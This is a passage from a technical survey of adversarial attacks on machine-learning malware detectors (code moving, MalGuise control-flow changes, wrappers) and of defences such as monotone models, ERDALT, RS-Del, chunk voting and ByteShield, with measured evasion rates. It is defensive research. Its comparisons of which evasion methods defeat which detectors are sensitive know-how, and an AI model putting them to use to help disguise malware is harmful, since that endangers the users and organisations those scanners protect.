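An attacker has little reason to change working code unless the defender cleans the file first. Lucas and colleagues tested an earlier attack by Kreuk and colleagues that adds bytes that never run. Its strongest version got 98% to 100% of malicious programs past three neural networks. The attack that Lucas and colleagues developed, which rewrites and moves working code, did about as well. The results differed only when the researchers masked sections without instructions, which stopped most of the attacks with added bytes but hardly affected those that changed working code.

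Lucas and colleagues trained two of the three networks, MalConv and AvastNet, on programs from a collection of 278,316 that first appeared on VirusTotal in 2020. The third network was Endgame. They set each network's threshold so that it flagged only 0.1% of harmless programs. For each network, they then chose 100 malicious programs that were not packed and that the models they had trained detected with high confidence.

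The table shows the percentage of those programs that evaded detection at least once when the attack moved code to another part of the file and made the file no more than 5% larger. In the first column, the attacker could see inside the network and had ten tries per program. In the second, the attacker saw only the scores and had three tries per program.

| Detector | Attacker sees the network's internals | Attacker sees only scores |
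|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 100 | 95 |
| AvastNet | 99 | 92 |
| Endgame | 100 | 59 |

Replacing and reordering instructions in place worked much less well, succeeding on at most 52% of programs. This half of the attack is also easier to undo, because a defender can normalize the changes by choosing one standard version of equivalent code.

The researchers also made 200 variants of each program by applying the same changes at random. At most four of the 100 programs had a variant that got past any of the networks. The full attack therefore succeeded because it used the detector to choose among many equivalent versions.

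Commercial products were more easily confused. A median of 55 of the 68 products on VirusTotal detected the original versions of the 95 programs from the UPX test. Random changes to the programs lowered the median to 43, and the guided attack lowered it to between 33 and 36. Random changes alone thus produced more than half of the guided attack's drop, probably because they broke signatures that matched exact sequences of code.

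Products whose vendors advertise machine learning did no better than the rest. A median of 12 out of 15 such products detected the originals, and 7 to 9 detected the altered versions. One popular product missed 85% of the files from one variant of the attack.

### An attack that survives code optimization

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors that analyse a program's structure handle attacks on code better than detectors that read raw bytes. Its attack, MalGuise, alters the program's control flow graph by making small changes around function calls. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's internals, and the attack works almost as well when the detector returns only verdicts as when it returns scores.

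They tried it on 10,000 malicious programs and three detectors, MalConv, Magic and MalGraph. Magic classifies a program by its control flow graph, and MalGraph combines that graph with a map of which functions call each other. They then put a code optimizer in front of each detector. The optimizer, an existing add-on for the disassembler IDA Pro, deletes instructions that have no effect and simplifies the control flow graph, much like the code normalizers of 2005 to 2007. The table gives the attack's success rate when the detectors flagged 1% of harmless programs.

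| Detector | Without the optimizer | With the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | 97.5 | 80.3 |
| Magic | 99.3 | 93.9 |
| MalConv | 97.8 | 74.6 |

With the optimizer, MalConv caught a quarter of the altered malware, up from about 2%. The optimizer was a general tool not designed to undo this attack, so the result shows what defenders can achieve with off-the-shelf software. A normalizer built for this attack would probably do better until the attacker protected the added instructions with opaque predicates.

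MalConv's high figure in the first column, 97.8%, comes from a tuned version of the attack. The default version succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The researchers then identified the kinds of added instruction that had worked most often and restricted the attack to those. An attacker can learn this once and use it on every later sample.

Ling and colleagues also wrote two detection rules from the standpoint of a defender who knows exactly how MalGuise works. They tested the rules on 15,000 altered malicious programs and 15,000 harmless ones.

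| Rule | Altered malware flagged | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The file has executable sections besides .text | 70.2 | 5.7 |
| The code contains the pattern that the attack leaves around calls | 96.9 | 52.2 |
| Both conditions hold | 67.8 | 3.0 |

The second rule catches nearly all the malware, but it also flags more than half of harmless software, because ordinary programs often contain similar code. Requiring both conditions lowers the false alarm rate to 3%, which is still too high for a scanner set at 1%, and misses about a third of the malware.

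The first rule misses so much because the attack does not always need a new section. If the extra instructions fit, the attack puts them in the gap after the program's own code. They then run as part of the program, so a cleaner that still treated the gap as filler would hide part of the malware from the detector.

The attack also worked on antivirus products running on a separate machine. Its default version got 11.3% of 1,000 malicious programs past Kaspersky, 31.9% past ClamAV, 36.0% past Comodo, 48.8% past McAfee and 70.6% past Microsoft Defender ATP. For Kaspersky, ClamAV and Comodo, between 88% and 98% of the files that got through had only one changed block of code. Such a small change may have broken a signature without misleading any model, as the random changes on VirusTotal seem to have done.

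### Attacks designed around preprocessing

In *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection*, Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021) criticized earlier attacks on image-based detectors because a simple preprocessing step could remove the added bytes. Their attack inserts instructions that have no net effect into the program's code, so removing padding or header content does not remove them. It succeeded 98% of the time on a public malware dataset, against a network that had classified unaltered files with 99% accuracy.

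The attack shows that image-based detectors need more than cleaning, but a stronger normalizer might still work. The 2005 malware normalizer looked for instructions with no net effect, and the optimizer in the MalGuise test removed some such instructions.

Attackers can avoid rewriting the malware's own instructions by using a wrapper program, which carries the original malware in encoded form and releases it at run time. Ceschin and Botacin relied on this kind of encoding to bypass all three models in Microsoft's 2020 competition.

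A wrapper is a form of packing, so a normalizer can counter it only by recovering the hidden program. Limiting the detector to code that can run does not help, because the wrapper's code does run. Attackers can also reuse the same wrapper for many different pieces of malware, so losing the overlay does not force them to rewrite instructions slowly, sample by sample.

Reusing a wrapper is also risky for the attacker, because once analysts have seen it, they can write a signature or an unpacker for it that makes every file using it easier to catch.

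### Are the new attacks still reusable?

In an overlay attack, the attacker can use the same location, content and procedure for every sample. An attacker who changes working code can reuse only the procedure, because each program has different instructions and requires a new search for changes that work. Random changes failed against the three networks, which suggests that attackers can rarely skip this search.

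Two studies tested attackers who only reuse old changes. *StratDef* (2022) examined a large set of successful attacks and kept those in which exactly the same changes had disguised several pieces of malware. This left 1,541 examples for the Android dataset DREBIN and 2,217 for Sleipnir, the Windows dataset that Wang and colleagues used. Most defences stayed above 90% accuracy against these examples. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) did the same for defences that switch between several models. Reused changes fooled most of these defences much less often than the other attacks did, but DeepMTD and MTDeep remained fairly easy to evade.

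These results favour the defender, but the studies counted a change as reused only if it was identical in every detail, and the examples came from attacks that had produced a separate set of changes for each sample. An attacker looking for one change that works on every sample would search differently and might do better. Neither result measures the effect of normalization.

### What the move costs an attacker

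When the attacker could see inside the network, the attacks by Lucas and colleagues that moved code took an average of 283 seconds per program on the researchers' computers, and those that replaced and reordered instructions took 4,424 seconds. At those rates, attacking 1,000 programs on a single computer would take about three days by moving code, or about seven weeks by replacing and reordering instructions. An attacker who sees only scores needs far longer, because querying the network after every attempted change made the attack take about 30 times as long.

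The extra time per file matters more to attackers who produce many files. Someone who sends one program to one company can easily spend a few hours on it. A delay of minutes per file would slow a group that produces thousands of variants a day to keep signatures from staying useful, though the group could rent more computers.

An attacker without a copy of the detector has to keep submitting files to it. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) counts the queries needed by MAB-Malware, a tool that learns which changes work. Its changes include adding overlays and sections, altering header fields and rewriting code. Against an ordinary random forest with EMBER's features, the tool averaged 16 to 31 queries per success, depending on the malware family.

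The researchers then retrained the detector on the successful attacks, attacked it again, and repeated the cycle until the tool found almost nothing new. The table shows the percentage of malware that evaded the detector at each stage.

| Malware family | Original detector | Retrained once | Retrained repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Strab | 77.36 | 45.28 | 1.89 |
| DCRat | 96.00 | 90.00 | 0 |

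For Strab, the average number of queries per success rose from 31 to 3,118, but the higher figure seems to describe a single success. The percentages fit a test set of 53 malicious Strab files, of which one file is 1.89%. The zero evasion rates also come from small samples. If none of about 50 files evades a detector, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

The more important limit is that training and testing used the same toolbox. The retrained detector had seen every kind of change the attacker could make, much like the normalized model that faced only the 35 covered transformations. The experiment shows that a defender can exhaust the changes one tool offers, but not what happens when the attacker switches to another tool.

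An attacker can append bytes knowing only where the file ends, but to move code, the attacker's tool has to disassemble the program, find its functions, and work out which instructions depend on each other. In the programs that Lucas and colleagues tested, the tool could change 89% of functions on average, and the attack failed more often on programs with few functions to change.

Such a tool can't process packed code, and neither can a normalizer. But the attacker usually has the unpacked program or its source code, and can rewrite the program before packing it, so the scanner has to undo both steps.

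Padding rarely breaks a program, but a mistake in moving code can crash it. Lucas and colleagues ran ten altered pieces of malware in a sandbox, and all ten contacted the same addresses and used the same files as before. Ling and colleagues tested the same attack on a larger sample and found that only 39% to 51% of the altered malware still behaved like the original. The figure for MalGuise was 91% to 94%.

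The size of the first test cannot explain this gap by itself. If half of all altered programs broke, ten successes in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. The two teams used different malware and judged success differently. The first team compared which addresses, files and system functions a program used, and the second compared the whole sequence of calls to Windows.

Some MalGuise failures occurred because a few samples kept data in their overlays that they needed at run time, and rebuilding the file damaged it. This dependence on overlay data makes removing overlays risky for defenders, but it can also hinder attackers.

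**Transfer between detectors.** An attacker who does not know which product the victim uses wants one altered file that evades them all. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* tested whether altered programs that fool one detector also fool others, using an extended version of the attack by Lucas and colleagues. Programs altered to fool MalConv did poorly against both a random forest with EMBER's features and ssdeep, which compares fingerprints of parts of a file. Programs altered to fool either of those also did poorly against the other detectors.

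The VirusTotal results fit this picture reasonably well. Files tuned to fool three research networks evaded only 7 to 10 more of the 68 products than randomly changed files did. Padding has an advantage against multiple products because a harmless-looking overlay affects any detector that reads the whole file. If cleaning pushes attackers to change code instead, they may have to prepare a separate version of their malware for each product they expect to meet.

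### Rewriting by language models

Language models could save attackers some of this work, because they can rewrite code without a hand-written rule for each change. But in the deobfuscation tests in the previous section, the models often changed what the code did. An attacker's rewrites would contain the same kinds of errors, and many of the rewritten programs would presumably not work.

Such errors are less of a problem for attackers than for defenders. An attacker can run each rewritten version and discard those that fail, and needs only one that works. A normalizer has to handle every file it receives, often without knowing what the original program was supposed to do. However, the tests measured how well models simplify code, not how often model-written variants would get past a scanner.

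The changes a model makes when it rewrites code would also be hard to list. A normalizer can reverse a fixed set of substitutions, as in the authorship experiment, but a model can reorganize a whole function in ways nobody has catalogued.

### What a fair test requires

The attacker in a test should search against the complete system, including the normalizer. An attack designed for the detector alone may consist mostly of changes that the normalizer erases, which would make the defence look better than it is. In the authorship experiment, this mistake would have changed the result by only 2.5 points, but that normalizer was close to exact for the changes it covered. A less exact normalizer would miss more changes that an informed attacker could find.

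The attacker should also have kinds of change that the defender did not prepare for. This made a much larger difference in the same experiment, at 21 points. One way to arrange it is to sort the known transformations into families *F*₁ to *F*ₖ, such as padding, section injection, moved code and wrappers. The defender builds a system *D*₋ᵢ without using family *F*ᵢ, and the attacker then uses only that family. The result to report is

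max over *i* of *E*(*D*₋ᵢ, *F*ᵢ),

where *E* is the share of malware that evades detection. An average would be misleading, because a real attacker can choose the family that works best.

Even this measures only families that somebody has already thought of. A competition like Microsoft's is more realistic because outsiders choose the attacks and the defenders learn about them afterwards, but it cannot show how much each part of a defence contributes.

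Evasion counts only if the malware still works, so the rate that matters is

usable evasion = share that evades × share of those that still work.

For MalGuise against MalGraph at 1% false positives, this is 97.5% × 91.8%, or about 90%. For the attack by Lucas and colleagues in the same test, it is 15.6% × 41.8%, or about 6.5%. Many tests change only a list of features, so they cannot measure the second factor.

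Malware does not always do the same thing twice, which makes it harder to check whether an altered program still works. Ling and colleagues ran each original program twice and measured how much its calls to Windows differed between runs. They set a limit that covered 99.5% of those differences, and counted an altered program as working if its calls differed from the original's by no more than that limit. This check can still miss damage to code that did not run in the sandbox.

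Detectors have to be compared at the same false positive rate. Against MalGraph, the attack by Lucas and colleagues succeeded 15.6% of the time when the detector flagged 1% of harmless programs and 52.3% when it flagged 0.1%. A stricter limit on false alarms makes evasion easier because the detector has to let more borderline files through. If a normalizer makes harmless programs look more suspicious, the tester has to raise the detection threshold before measuring evasion, or the defence will look stronger just because it flags more files.

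Finally, attack success rates should be reported with how the samples were chosen and how many tries were allowed. At the same false positive rate of 0.1%, Lucas and colleagues got all 100 of their programs past MalConv, while Ling and colleagues, using the same attack on their own MalConv, succeeded 39.7% of the time. Lucas and colleagues had chosen small, unpacked programs and counted a success if any of ten tries worked. Ling and colleagues started from 10,000 samples without that selection. They suggest that the attack does poorly because it ignores the features each detector uses, but this hardly explains the result for MalConv, which reads the raw bytes that the attack was designed to change.

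## What protects a detector from content that cannot be stripped?

Cleaning leaves injected sections in place, so the detector has to withstand whatever they contain. Some designs do this fairly well without a dedicated defence, such as the graph model whose detection rate barely changed under section injection. Other methods are designed to resist the added content without having to find it. Monotone detectors never treat a feature as evidence that a file is harmless, while the voting methods classify many pieces or incomplete copies of a file and count the results.

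### Scores that can only rise

A detector is monotone if adding a feature to a program never lowers its malware score. Suppose a linear detector uses four features and flags any program whose total score is 3 or more.

| Feature | Ordinary weight | Monotone weight |
|---|---|---|
| Writes into another program's memory | 3 | 3 |
| Encrypts the user's files | 2 | 2 |
| Contains a help file | −2 | 0 |
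| Contains an uninstaller | −2 | 0 |

Malware with the first two features scores 5 on both versions. If the attacker adds a help file and an uninstaller, the ordinary score falls to 1 and the malware goes undetected, but the monotone score stays at 5.

Suppose a harmless backup tool has all four features. The ordinary detector scores it 1, and the monotone detector scores it 5, which is a false alarm. Different monotone weights cannot fix this, because the tool has every feature of the malware and two more, so any monotone detector must score it at least as high as the malware.

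Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) proposed this defence in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, and trained and tested it on over a million programs from VirusTotal. Their detector caught 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features. Microsoft explains that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade such a model. Malware often needs those features, but packing can hide them from a static detector.

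*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) attributes the lost detections to the strength of the requirement, which also covers harmless files. It proposes the weaker requirement that no insertion may make a malicious PDF appear harmless. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) limits how far an attacker can lower a score by changing any or all of the features that are easy to set to any value. If the limit is 2 and the threshold is 3, a program that scores 5 stays flagged whatever the attacker does to those features.

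The principle also works on records of what a program does when it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, new lines in the record can only raise the probability of malware, so harmless-looking activity cannot undo earlier evidence.

A detector has to be monotone all the way from the file to the final score. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of MalConv that has no negative weights but loses its protection if its last step is softmax, which converts separate scores for "harmless" and "malicious" into probabilities. Added content can then raise the harmless score by more than the malicious one.

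### What monotonicity costs on Android

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) has the most recent measurements, comparing ordinary and monotone detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The researchers trained the detectors on the first year, added 400 newly labelled apps a month, and tested on the last 30 months. The attacker could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps.

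Their own detector, MalSets, converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value at each position across the lists. An added feature can therefore raise a value but not lower it, much as in MalConv. The final layer has no negative weights, so a higher value cannot lower the score. The table gives F1 scores without an attack, as percentages.

| Type of detector | Ordinary | Monotone |
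|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network that adds up its features | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

No attack evaded any of the monotone versions, which was mathematically guaranteed because every attack only added features. The strongest attack got at least 96% of the detected malware past each ordinary version in the table. The researchers also tried removing negative weights from only the last layer of the third detector. Its F1 score fell to 17.5%, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time because added features could lower values in earlier layers.

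MalSets probably loses less than the others partly because it uses every feature, while they use a fixed list of 10,000. With the fixed list, 32% of malware was like the malware in the backup-tool example, in that some harmless app contained all its features. With every feature included, the share was 3%. Herzog and colleagues leave open what happens when an attacker removes malicious features without breaking the malware.

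### Learning the preprocessing

Android apps suit this method because a detector can treat them as sets of features. PE files are harder. EMBER, for instance, records each byte value's share of the file, so appending zeros lowers the share of every other value. A detector whose score is a monotone function of these shares can therefore still give a lower score after an attacker adds content.

The preprocessing step in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* is meant to protect a detector from content that cannot be stripped. If the attacker's changes can never lower the step's output, they can never lower the score, because the score is an increasing function of that output. Normalize-and-predict is the special case where preprocessing removes the changes.

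The paper also proves the converse, that every robust detector can take this form. But the preprocessing could simply compute the robust detector's verdict and the second step could pass it on, so the theorem gives engineers no way to find useful preprocessing without already having a robust detector.

The paper's framework, ERDALT, learns the preprocessing from pairs of original and altered programs. For example, if an attacker replaces one call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx, the first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, so adding the two counts cancels the change. Wang and colleagues achieved a similar effect by merging equivalent functions.

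ERDALT does this with a linear layer *L*. During training, it penalizes the layer whenever a known change *δ* produces a negative output. If *L*(*δ*) ≥ 0 for every possible change, then a chain of changes gives

*L*(*x* + *δ*₁ + … + *δ*ₙ) = *L*(*x*) + *L*(*δ*₁) + … + *L*(*δ*ₙ) ≥ *L*(*x*),

and the monotone layers that follow cannot lower the score. This proof needs a finite, complete list of changes, each with the same effect on every program. Appending 100 kilobytes breaks that assumption, because it shifts the byte shares of a small file far more than those of a large one. The paper accordingly calls ERDALT empirically robust and does not claim a certificate for it.

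### ERDALT's results

The researchers trained on 12,000 harmless programs and 12,000 malicious ones from 120 families, then tested on 4,611 harmless programs and 55,000 malicious ones from 550 other families. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught, giving each attack one minute, and counted the share it still caught after all eight. Each defence could learn from 1,033 altered programs.

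| Detector | AUC (%) | Robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, EMBER features | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Monotone decision trees, EMBER features | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| Neural network, EMBER features | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Monotone neural network, EMBER features | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| ERDALT | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5 | 100 |
| Random forest, only features the known attacks never lowered | 95.2 | 100 |
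| Monotone decision trees, 40 hand-picked features | 76.2 | 100 |

Monotone models without suitable preprocessing were slightly easier to evade than ordinary ones. Most of ERDALT's improvement came from its linear layer. Adding that layer to the ordinary network, without the monotone constraint, raised robustness to 91.0% and AUC to 94.3%.

Whether ERDALT loses accuracy depends on the model it is compared with. Its AUC is 1.4 points higher than the ordinary neural network's but 4.5 points lower than that of the ordinary decision trees. A random forest with adversarial training had an AUC of 97.6% and resisted about 95% of attacks, so it was about as robust as ERDALT and better at distinguishing malware. The random forest with selected features beat ERDALT on both AUC and robustness, although its robustness is not proven either.

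All the attacks came from one toolkit, which favours defences that learn from examples. With only 200 files, the true evasion rate could still be about 1.5% even if measured robustness is 100%. The paper does not give detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, and these can fall much further than AUC.

### Deleting bytes at random

A detector that reads raw bytes has no list of features to constrain. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) protects such a detector by making 1,000 copies of the file, deleting each byte of each copy with a fixed probability, classifying what is left and taking a vote. Huang and colleagues train MalConv on similarly damaged files so that it can classify files with missing bytes.

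Suppose each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion and the attacker inserts 137 bytes. The chance that a copy contains none of the inserted bytes is 0.995¹³⁷, or 50.3%, so in just over half the copies the classifier receives only what it might have received without the attack. If it nearly always recognizes the malware in such copies, the attacker cannot win the vote.

For a simple majority vote, the certificate covers up to

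*r* = ⌊log(3/2 − *μ*) / log *p*⌋

edits, where *p* is the deletion probability and *μ* is the probability that the classifier gives the winning verdict on a random copy. The edits can be any mix of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, anywhere in the file. Since nobody can compute *μ* exactly, the researchers estimate a lower bound from another 4,000 copies, and the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

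Even a unanimous vote certifies only 138 bytes when *p* is 99.5%. The median in the tests was 137, so a better classifier could hardly improve it. The defender can raise *p*, but accuracy then suffers:

| Deletion probability | Median certified change | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 98.9% |
| 99% | 68 bytes | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 137 bytes | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 688 bytes | 83.7% |

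On a larger collection from VirusTotal, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion probability of 99%. Changing the voting threshold to favour the malicious verdict raised the median for malware on the first dataset up to 582 bytes with the same accuracy.

Changing 128 bytes can be enough to break a signature match. Huang and colleagues ran one set of rules on a sample of programs and found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes had triggered the rule. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in their tests, and attackers who pad files or inject sections add thousands of times more. RS-Del still helped against attacks beyond the limit of its certificate. Four of six published attacks succeeded less often against it than against undefended MalConv.

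### Voting on chunks

Attackers usually add content in a few large blocks, and random deletion leaves traces of each block in every copy. Gibert and colleagues' detector instead cuts the file into chunks of, say, 512 bytes, classifies each one separately, and flags the file if at least half look malicious. An inserted block can then change only the classifications of the chunks it occupies.

Inserted bytes would normally push everything after them into different chunks. To prevent this, a preprocessing step pads the headers and each section with zeros to fill a whole number of chunks. This padding is a small normalization step in a method that otherwise does not need to know where the attack is.

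If the attacker inserts *p* bytes and each chunk has *z* bytes, the certificate allows for

Δ = ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1

affected chunks. The verdict is safe if malicious votes outnumber harmless ones by at least Δ. For overwritten bytes the lead must be 2Δ, because each overwritten chunk can take a vote from one side and give it to the other.

For example, a file of 102,400 bytes has 200 chunks. If 170 look malicious and 30 look harmless, the lead is 140, which is enough to certify the verdict against either one inserted block of up to 71,168 bytes or one overwritten block of up to 35,328 bytes. RS-Del's certificate would cover at most a few hundred bytes.

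With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, the detector kept a certified correct verdict for 94.94% of files when the inserted content was a tenth of the original file size. The figure fell to 85.57% at half the size, 43.06% at nine tenths, and zero at the full size, where the new chunks can cancel even a unanimous vote. When content was overwritten instead of inserted, the figure reached zero with half the file overwritten.

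The researchers also ran attacks on 500 malicious programs. The table shows the percentage detected.

| Attack | Undefended MalConv | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 96.8 |
| Padding and gap filling, 10,000 bytes | 85.0 | 95.8 |
| 4,096 bytes before the first section | 35.6 | 96.6 |
| Ten injected sections | 26.2 | 96.2 |
| Content added at the ends of sections | 22.2 | 96.0 |
| All of these combined | 33.0 | 85.2 |

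The paper also reports that chunk voting beat RS-Del, but the comparison is not a fair test of random deletion because it used a deletion probability of 3%, while Huang and colleagues had used 90% to 99.9%.

Chunk voting can reduce accuracy on unaltered files because no chunk shows the structure of the whole program. MalConv lost only about 1 point on the test set, but another network, AvastConv, fell from 98.43% to 86.89% on the validation set. The vote could also miss a small malicious component in a large, otherwise harmless program, since most chunks would be harmless even if the attacker added nothing.

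### ByteShield: hiding one stretch at a time

*ByteShield* (Gibert and Manya, 2025) slides a mask along the file and makes a copy at each position, replacing the bytes under the mask with a blank symbol and leaving most of the file intact. A detector classifies each copy separately, and ByteShield labels the file malware if the detector flags at least *T* copies. If the mask hides the attacker's content in some copies, the detector should recognize the malware in those.

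The mask covers a fixed percentage of the file and moves by a smaller percentage each time. In a file of 1,000,000 bytes, a 50% mask hides 500,000 bytes, and moving it in 1% steps of 10,000 bytes produces about 50 masked copies. The researchers used EMBER's 400,000 harmless and 400,000 malicious programs, with 80% for training MalConv and 10% each for validation and testing. During training, they masked a random stretch of every file.

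Training on masked files is essential. With a 50% mask, a 1% step and *T* = 1, the system wrongly flagged 15.24% of harmless programs when MalConv had trained on whole files, and 2.39% when it had trained on masked ones. The detection rate was over 98% in both cases.

A higher *T* reduces false alarms further. With a 20% mask, raising *T* from 1 to 15 lowered the false positive rate from 1.92% to 0.43% but also lowered detection from 97.85% to 96.81%. Gibert and Manya recommend a *T* of 2 or 3. The table compares F1 scores on unaltered files and the average time per file.

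| Detector | F1 (%) | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended MalConv | 98.55 | 0.0021 |
| RS-Del, 97% deletion | 96.32 | 0.1923 |
| Chunk voting, 5 chunks | 96.23 | 0.0022 |
| Chunk voting, 50 chunks | 93.40 | 0.0022 |
| ByteShield, 50% mask, 1% step, *T* = 2 | 98.62 | 0.0226 |
| ByteShield, 50% mask, 5% step, *T* = 2 | 98.72 | 0.0064 |

ByteShield thus loses almost no accuracy by this measure. It also held up slightly better than undefended MalConv on newer programs from 2019 and 2020.

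The attacks added content equal to 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of each file's size to 500 malicious programs. The added content started as bytes from harmless programs, and an optimizer tested 3,000 variations. Undefended MalConv's detection rate fell from 98% to around 20% with the smallest additions and kept falling towards zero as they grew. Chunk voting's detection rate held up against small additions but fell to nearly zero when the added content was as large as the original file.

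The four attacks put the content in different places, and ByteShield resisted all of them best with masks of 40% or 50%:

| Attack | Position of the added content | Detection by ByteShield with a 50% mask |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | One block at the end | Higher than the other defences; falls as *T* rises |
| Shift | One block between the headers and the first section | Higher than the other defences; falls as *T* rises |
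| Code caves | Pieces at the ends of existing sections | About 91% to 97% for *T* from 1 to 10 |
| Section injection | Up to five new sections | About 94% to 98% for *T* from 1 to 10 |

The ranges cover all four sizes and come from the paper's graphs. For padding and shift, the paper gives no exact figures.

### How far ByteShield's argument reaches

Gibert and Manya call the defence secure by design because content under the mask cannot influence the detector. This holds only if the added content is one contiguous block small enough to fit under the mask. If the original program has *L* bytes and the attacker adds *p*, a 50% mask covers (*L* + *p*)/2 bytes, so the block fits only if *p* ≤ *L*. The largest attack in the experiment was exactly at this limit. The 2024 XWorm file, whose overlay was more than a thousand times the size of the program, far exceeded it.

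The detector must also recognize the malware from the bytes the mask leaves visible. If an attacker appends 100,000 bytes to a malicious program of 1,000,000 bytes, the mask covers 550,000 bytes, so a copy that hides all the added content also hides 450,000 bytes of the malware. The paper's proof assumes that this copy gets a different verdict from the others. But if the hidden bytes include the code that would identify the program as malware, this copy may look as harmless as the others.

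One copy with all the added content hidden is enough only when *T* is 1. The number of such copies depends on where the content is. In an altered file of 1,000,000 bytes, with a 50% mask and a 1% step, 41 mask positions hide a 100,000-byte block that ends in the middle of the file. Only one position hides the same block at the end of the file, because the mask has to reach the last byte. Usually only one position hides a block just after the headers, too.

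The argument therefore does not cover padding and shift attacks at the recommended settings, where *T* is at least 2. ByteShield still caught most malware modified by these attacks because hiding part of the content was often enough. There is no proof that it will be enough, and MalConv can respond strongly to a single visible window.

The paper's pseudocode and tables also disagree on the number of copies. The pseudocode includes a mask at the end of the file, but the tables count one copy fewer. With a 50% mask and a 5% step, for example, the tables give ten copies, and detection dropped to zero once *T* exceeded 10, which suggests the experiments made only ten. If so, the last 5% of the file stayed visible in every copy. Adding one mask that ends at the last byte would fix this.

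Gibert and Manya concede that formal certification does not extend to content split across the file, since one mask may not cover all the pieces. They argue that some pieces influence the detector more than others, so hiding those can be enough. The results for code caves and section injection support this, at least against an optimizer limited to 3,000 attempts on additions that could exceed 100,000 bytes.

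### Compared with normalization

| Method | Must it know the region? | Large additions | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay removal | Yes | Protects at any size, in the overlay only | No protection |
| Monotone detector | No, but its features must only rise | Protects at any size | Protects only if no feature falls |
| RS-Del | No | Certificate covers up to a few hundred bytes | Certificate covers small changes |
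| Chunk voting | Only section boundaries | Certificate ends below the size of the original file | Certificate covers changes to a limited number of chunks |
| ByteShield | No | Argument covers one block that fits under the mask | Not tested |

The voting methods could help when a normalizer cannot locate the content an attacker has added, but only up to a certain size. Deleting the overlay first would stop an attacker from reaching that size with padding. The attacker could still inject sections as large as the program itself, which is enough to prevent chunk voting from certifying its result. Among these methods, only a monotone detector tolerates added content of any size in any location.

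Code-rewriting attacks are harder for the voting methods because they can alter many places at once. In chunk voting, even a tiny overwritten block counts as two affected chunks, since it might cross a boundary, and the lead must be at least twice the number of affected chunks. The example file, with its lead of 140 votes, could withstand changes in at most 35 places, even if each was only a few bytes long. A code normalizer has no such limit for the substitutions it can reverse.

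RS-Del is the only one of the three voting methods with results against rewritten code. It lowered the success rate of Lucas and colleagues' code-moving attack by 20 percentage points, although most of the attack's changes were probably too large for RS-Del's certificate to cover. Gibert and Manya left out both of Lucas and colleagues' attacks because they had no licence for the disassembler the attacks required.

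## What does normalization cost in a working antivirus scanner?

A commercial scanner passes each file through several stages, and a normalizer that helps one stage can harm another. The stages that need the least computation usually come first. The scanner checks the file against lists of known programs, then searches it for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. A machine-learning model scores the files that remain, and a sandbox or emulator runs some of them.

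Antivirus vendors keep the details of their scanners secret, so researchers have built their own. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) combines 2,700 public signature rules with MalConv, the EMBER trees and Nebula, a neural network that classifies programs by their behavior in an emulator. SLIFER stops as soon as one stage flags the file.

### Which version of the file should each stage receive?

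| Stage | Version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of known harmless files | Original | The list stores fingerprints of whole files, and any change alters the fingerprint |
| Check of the publisher's digital signature | Original | Cleaning invalidates it |
| Signature rules | Both | Padding can disable some rules, and cleaning can delete what others look for |
| Machine-learning model | Normal form | The guarantee fails if the model also receives the original |
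| Sandbox or emulator | Original | The program may need data from its own overlay |

The SLIFER tests show why signature rules may need both the original and normalized versions of a file. The tests used GAMMA to pad malicious programs until the EMBER trees classified them as benign, which worked for 469 of 1,000. Two of these also escaped signature rules that had matched the unpadded programs. Those rules applied only to files below a certain size, and the padding had pushed the programs over the limit. Removing the overlay would bring them back under the limit.

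But size limits also help prevent false alarms. When a cleaner deletes a harmless installer's overlay, the installer shrinks too, so a rule that used to skip it for being too large might now flag it.

Section injection also caused rules to match twenty malicious programs that no rule had matched before the attack, because the injected content contained suspicious material. Some of it carried traces of AutoIt, a scripting language that malware authors often use. Cleaning the overlay and headers would preserve this evidence, but removing injected sections would delete it. The scanner also needs the original file for rules that look for a packer's section names or for settings stored in the overlay.

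Searching a file twice takes little time, since SLIFER's rules needed about 0.03 seconds for a malicious file and 0.07 seconds for a harmless one. A case in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) suggests that false alarms are the greater risk. One rule had an exception for a harmless telemetry program. When GAMMA copied fragments of that program into malware, the exception no longer applied and the rule flagged the malware. A normalizer could cause a false alarm on a harmless program by deleting the part that an exception depends on, so vendors would have to test their rules on normalized harmless files too.

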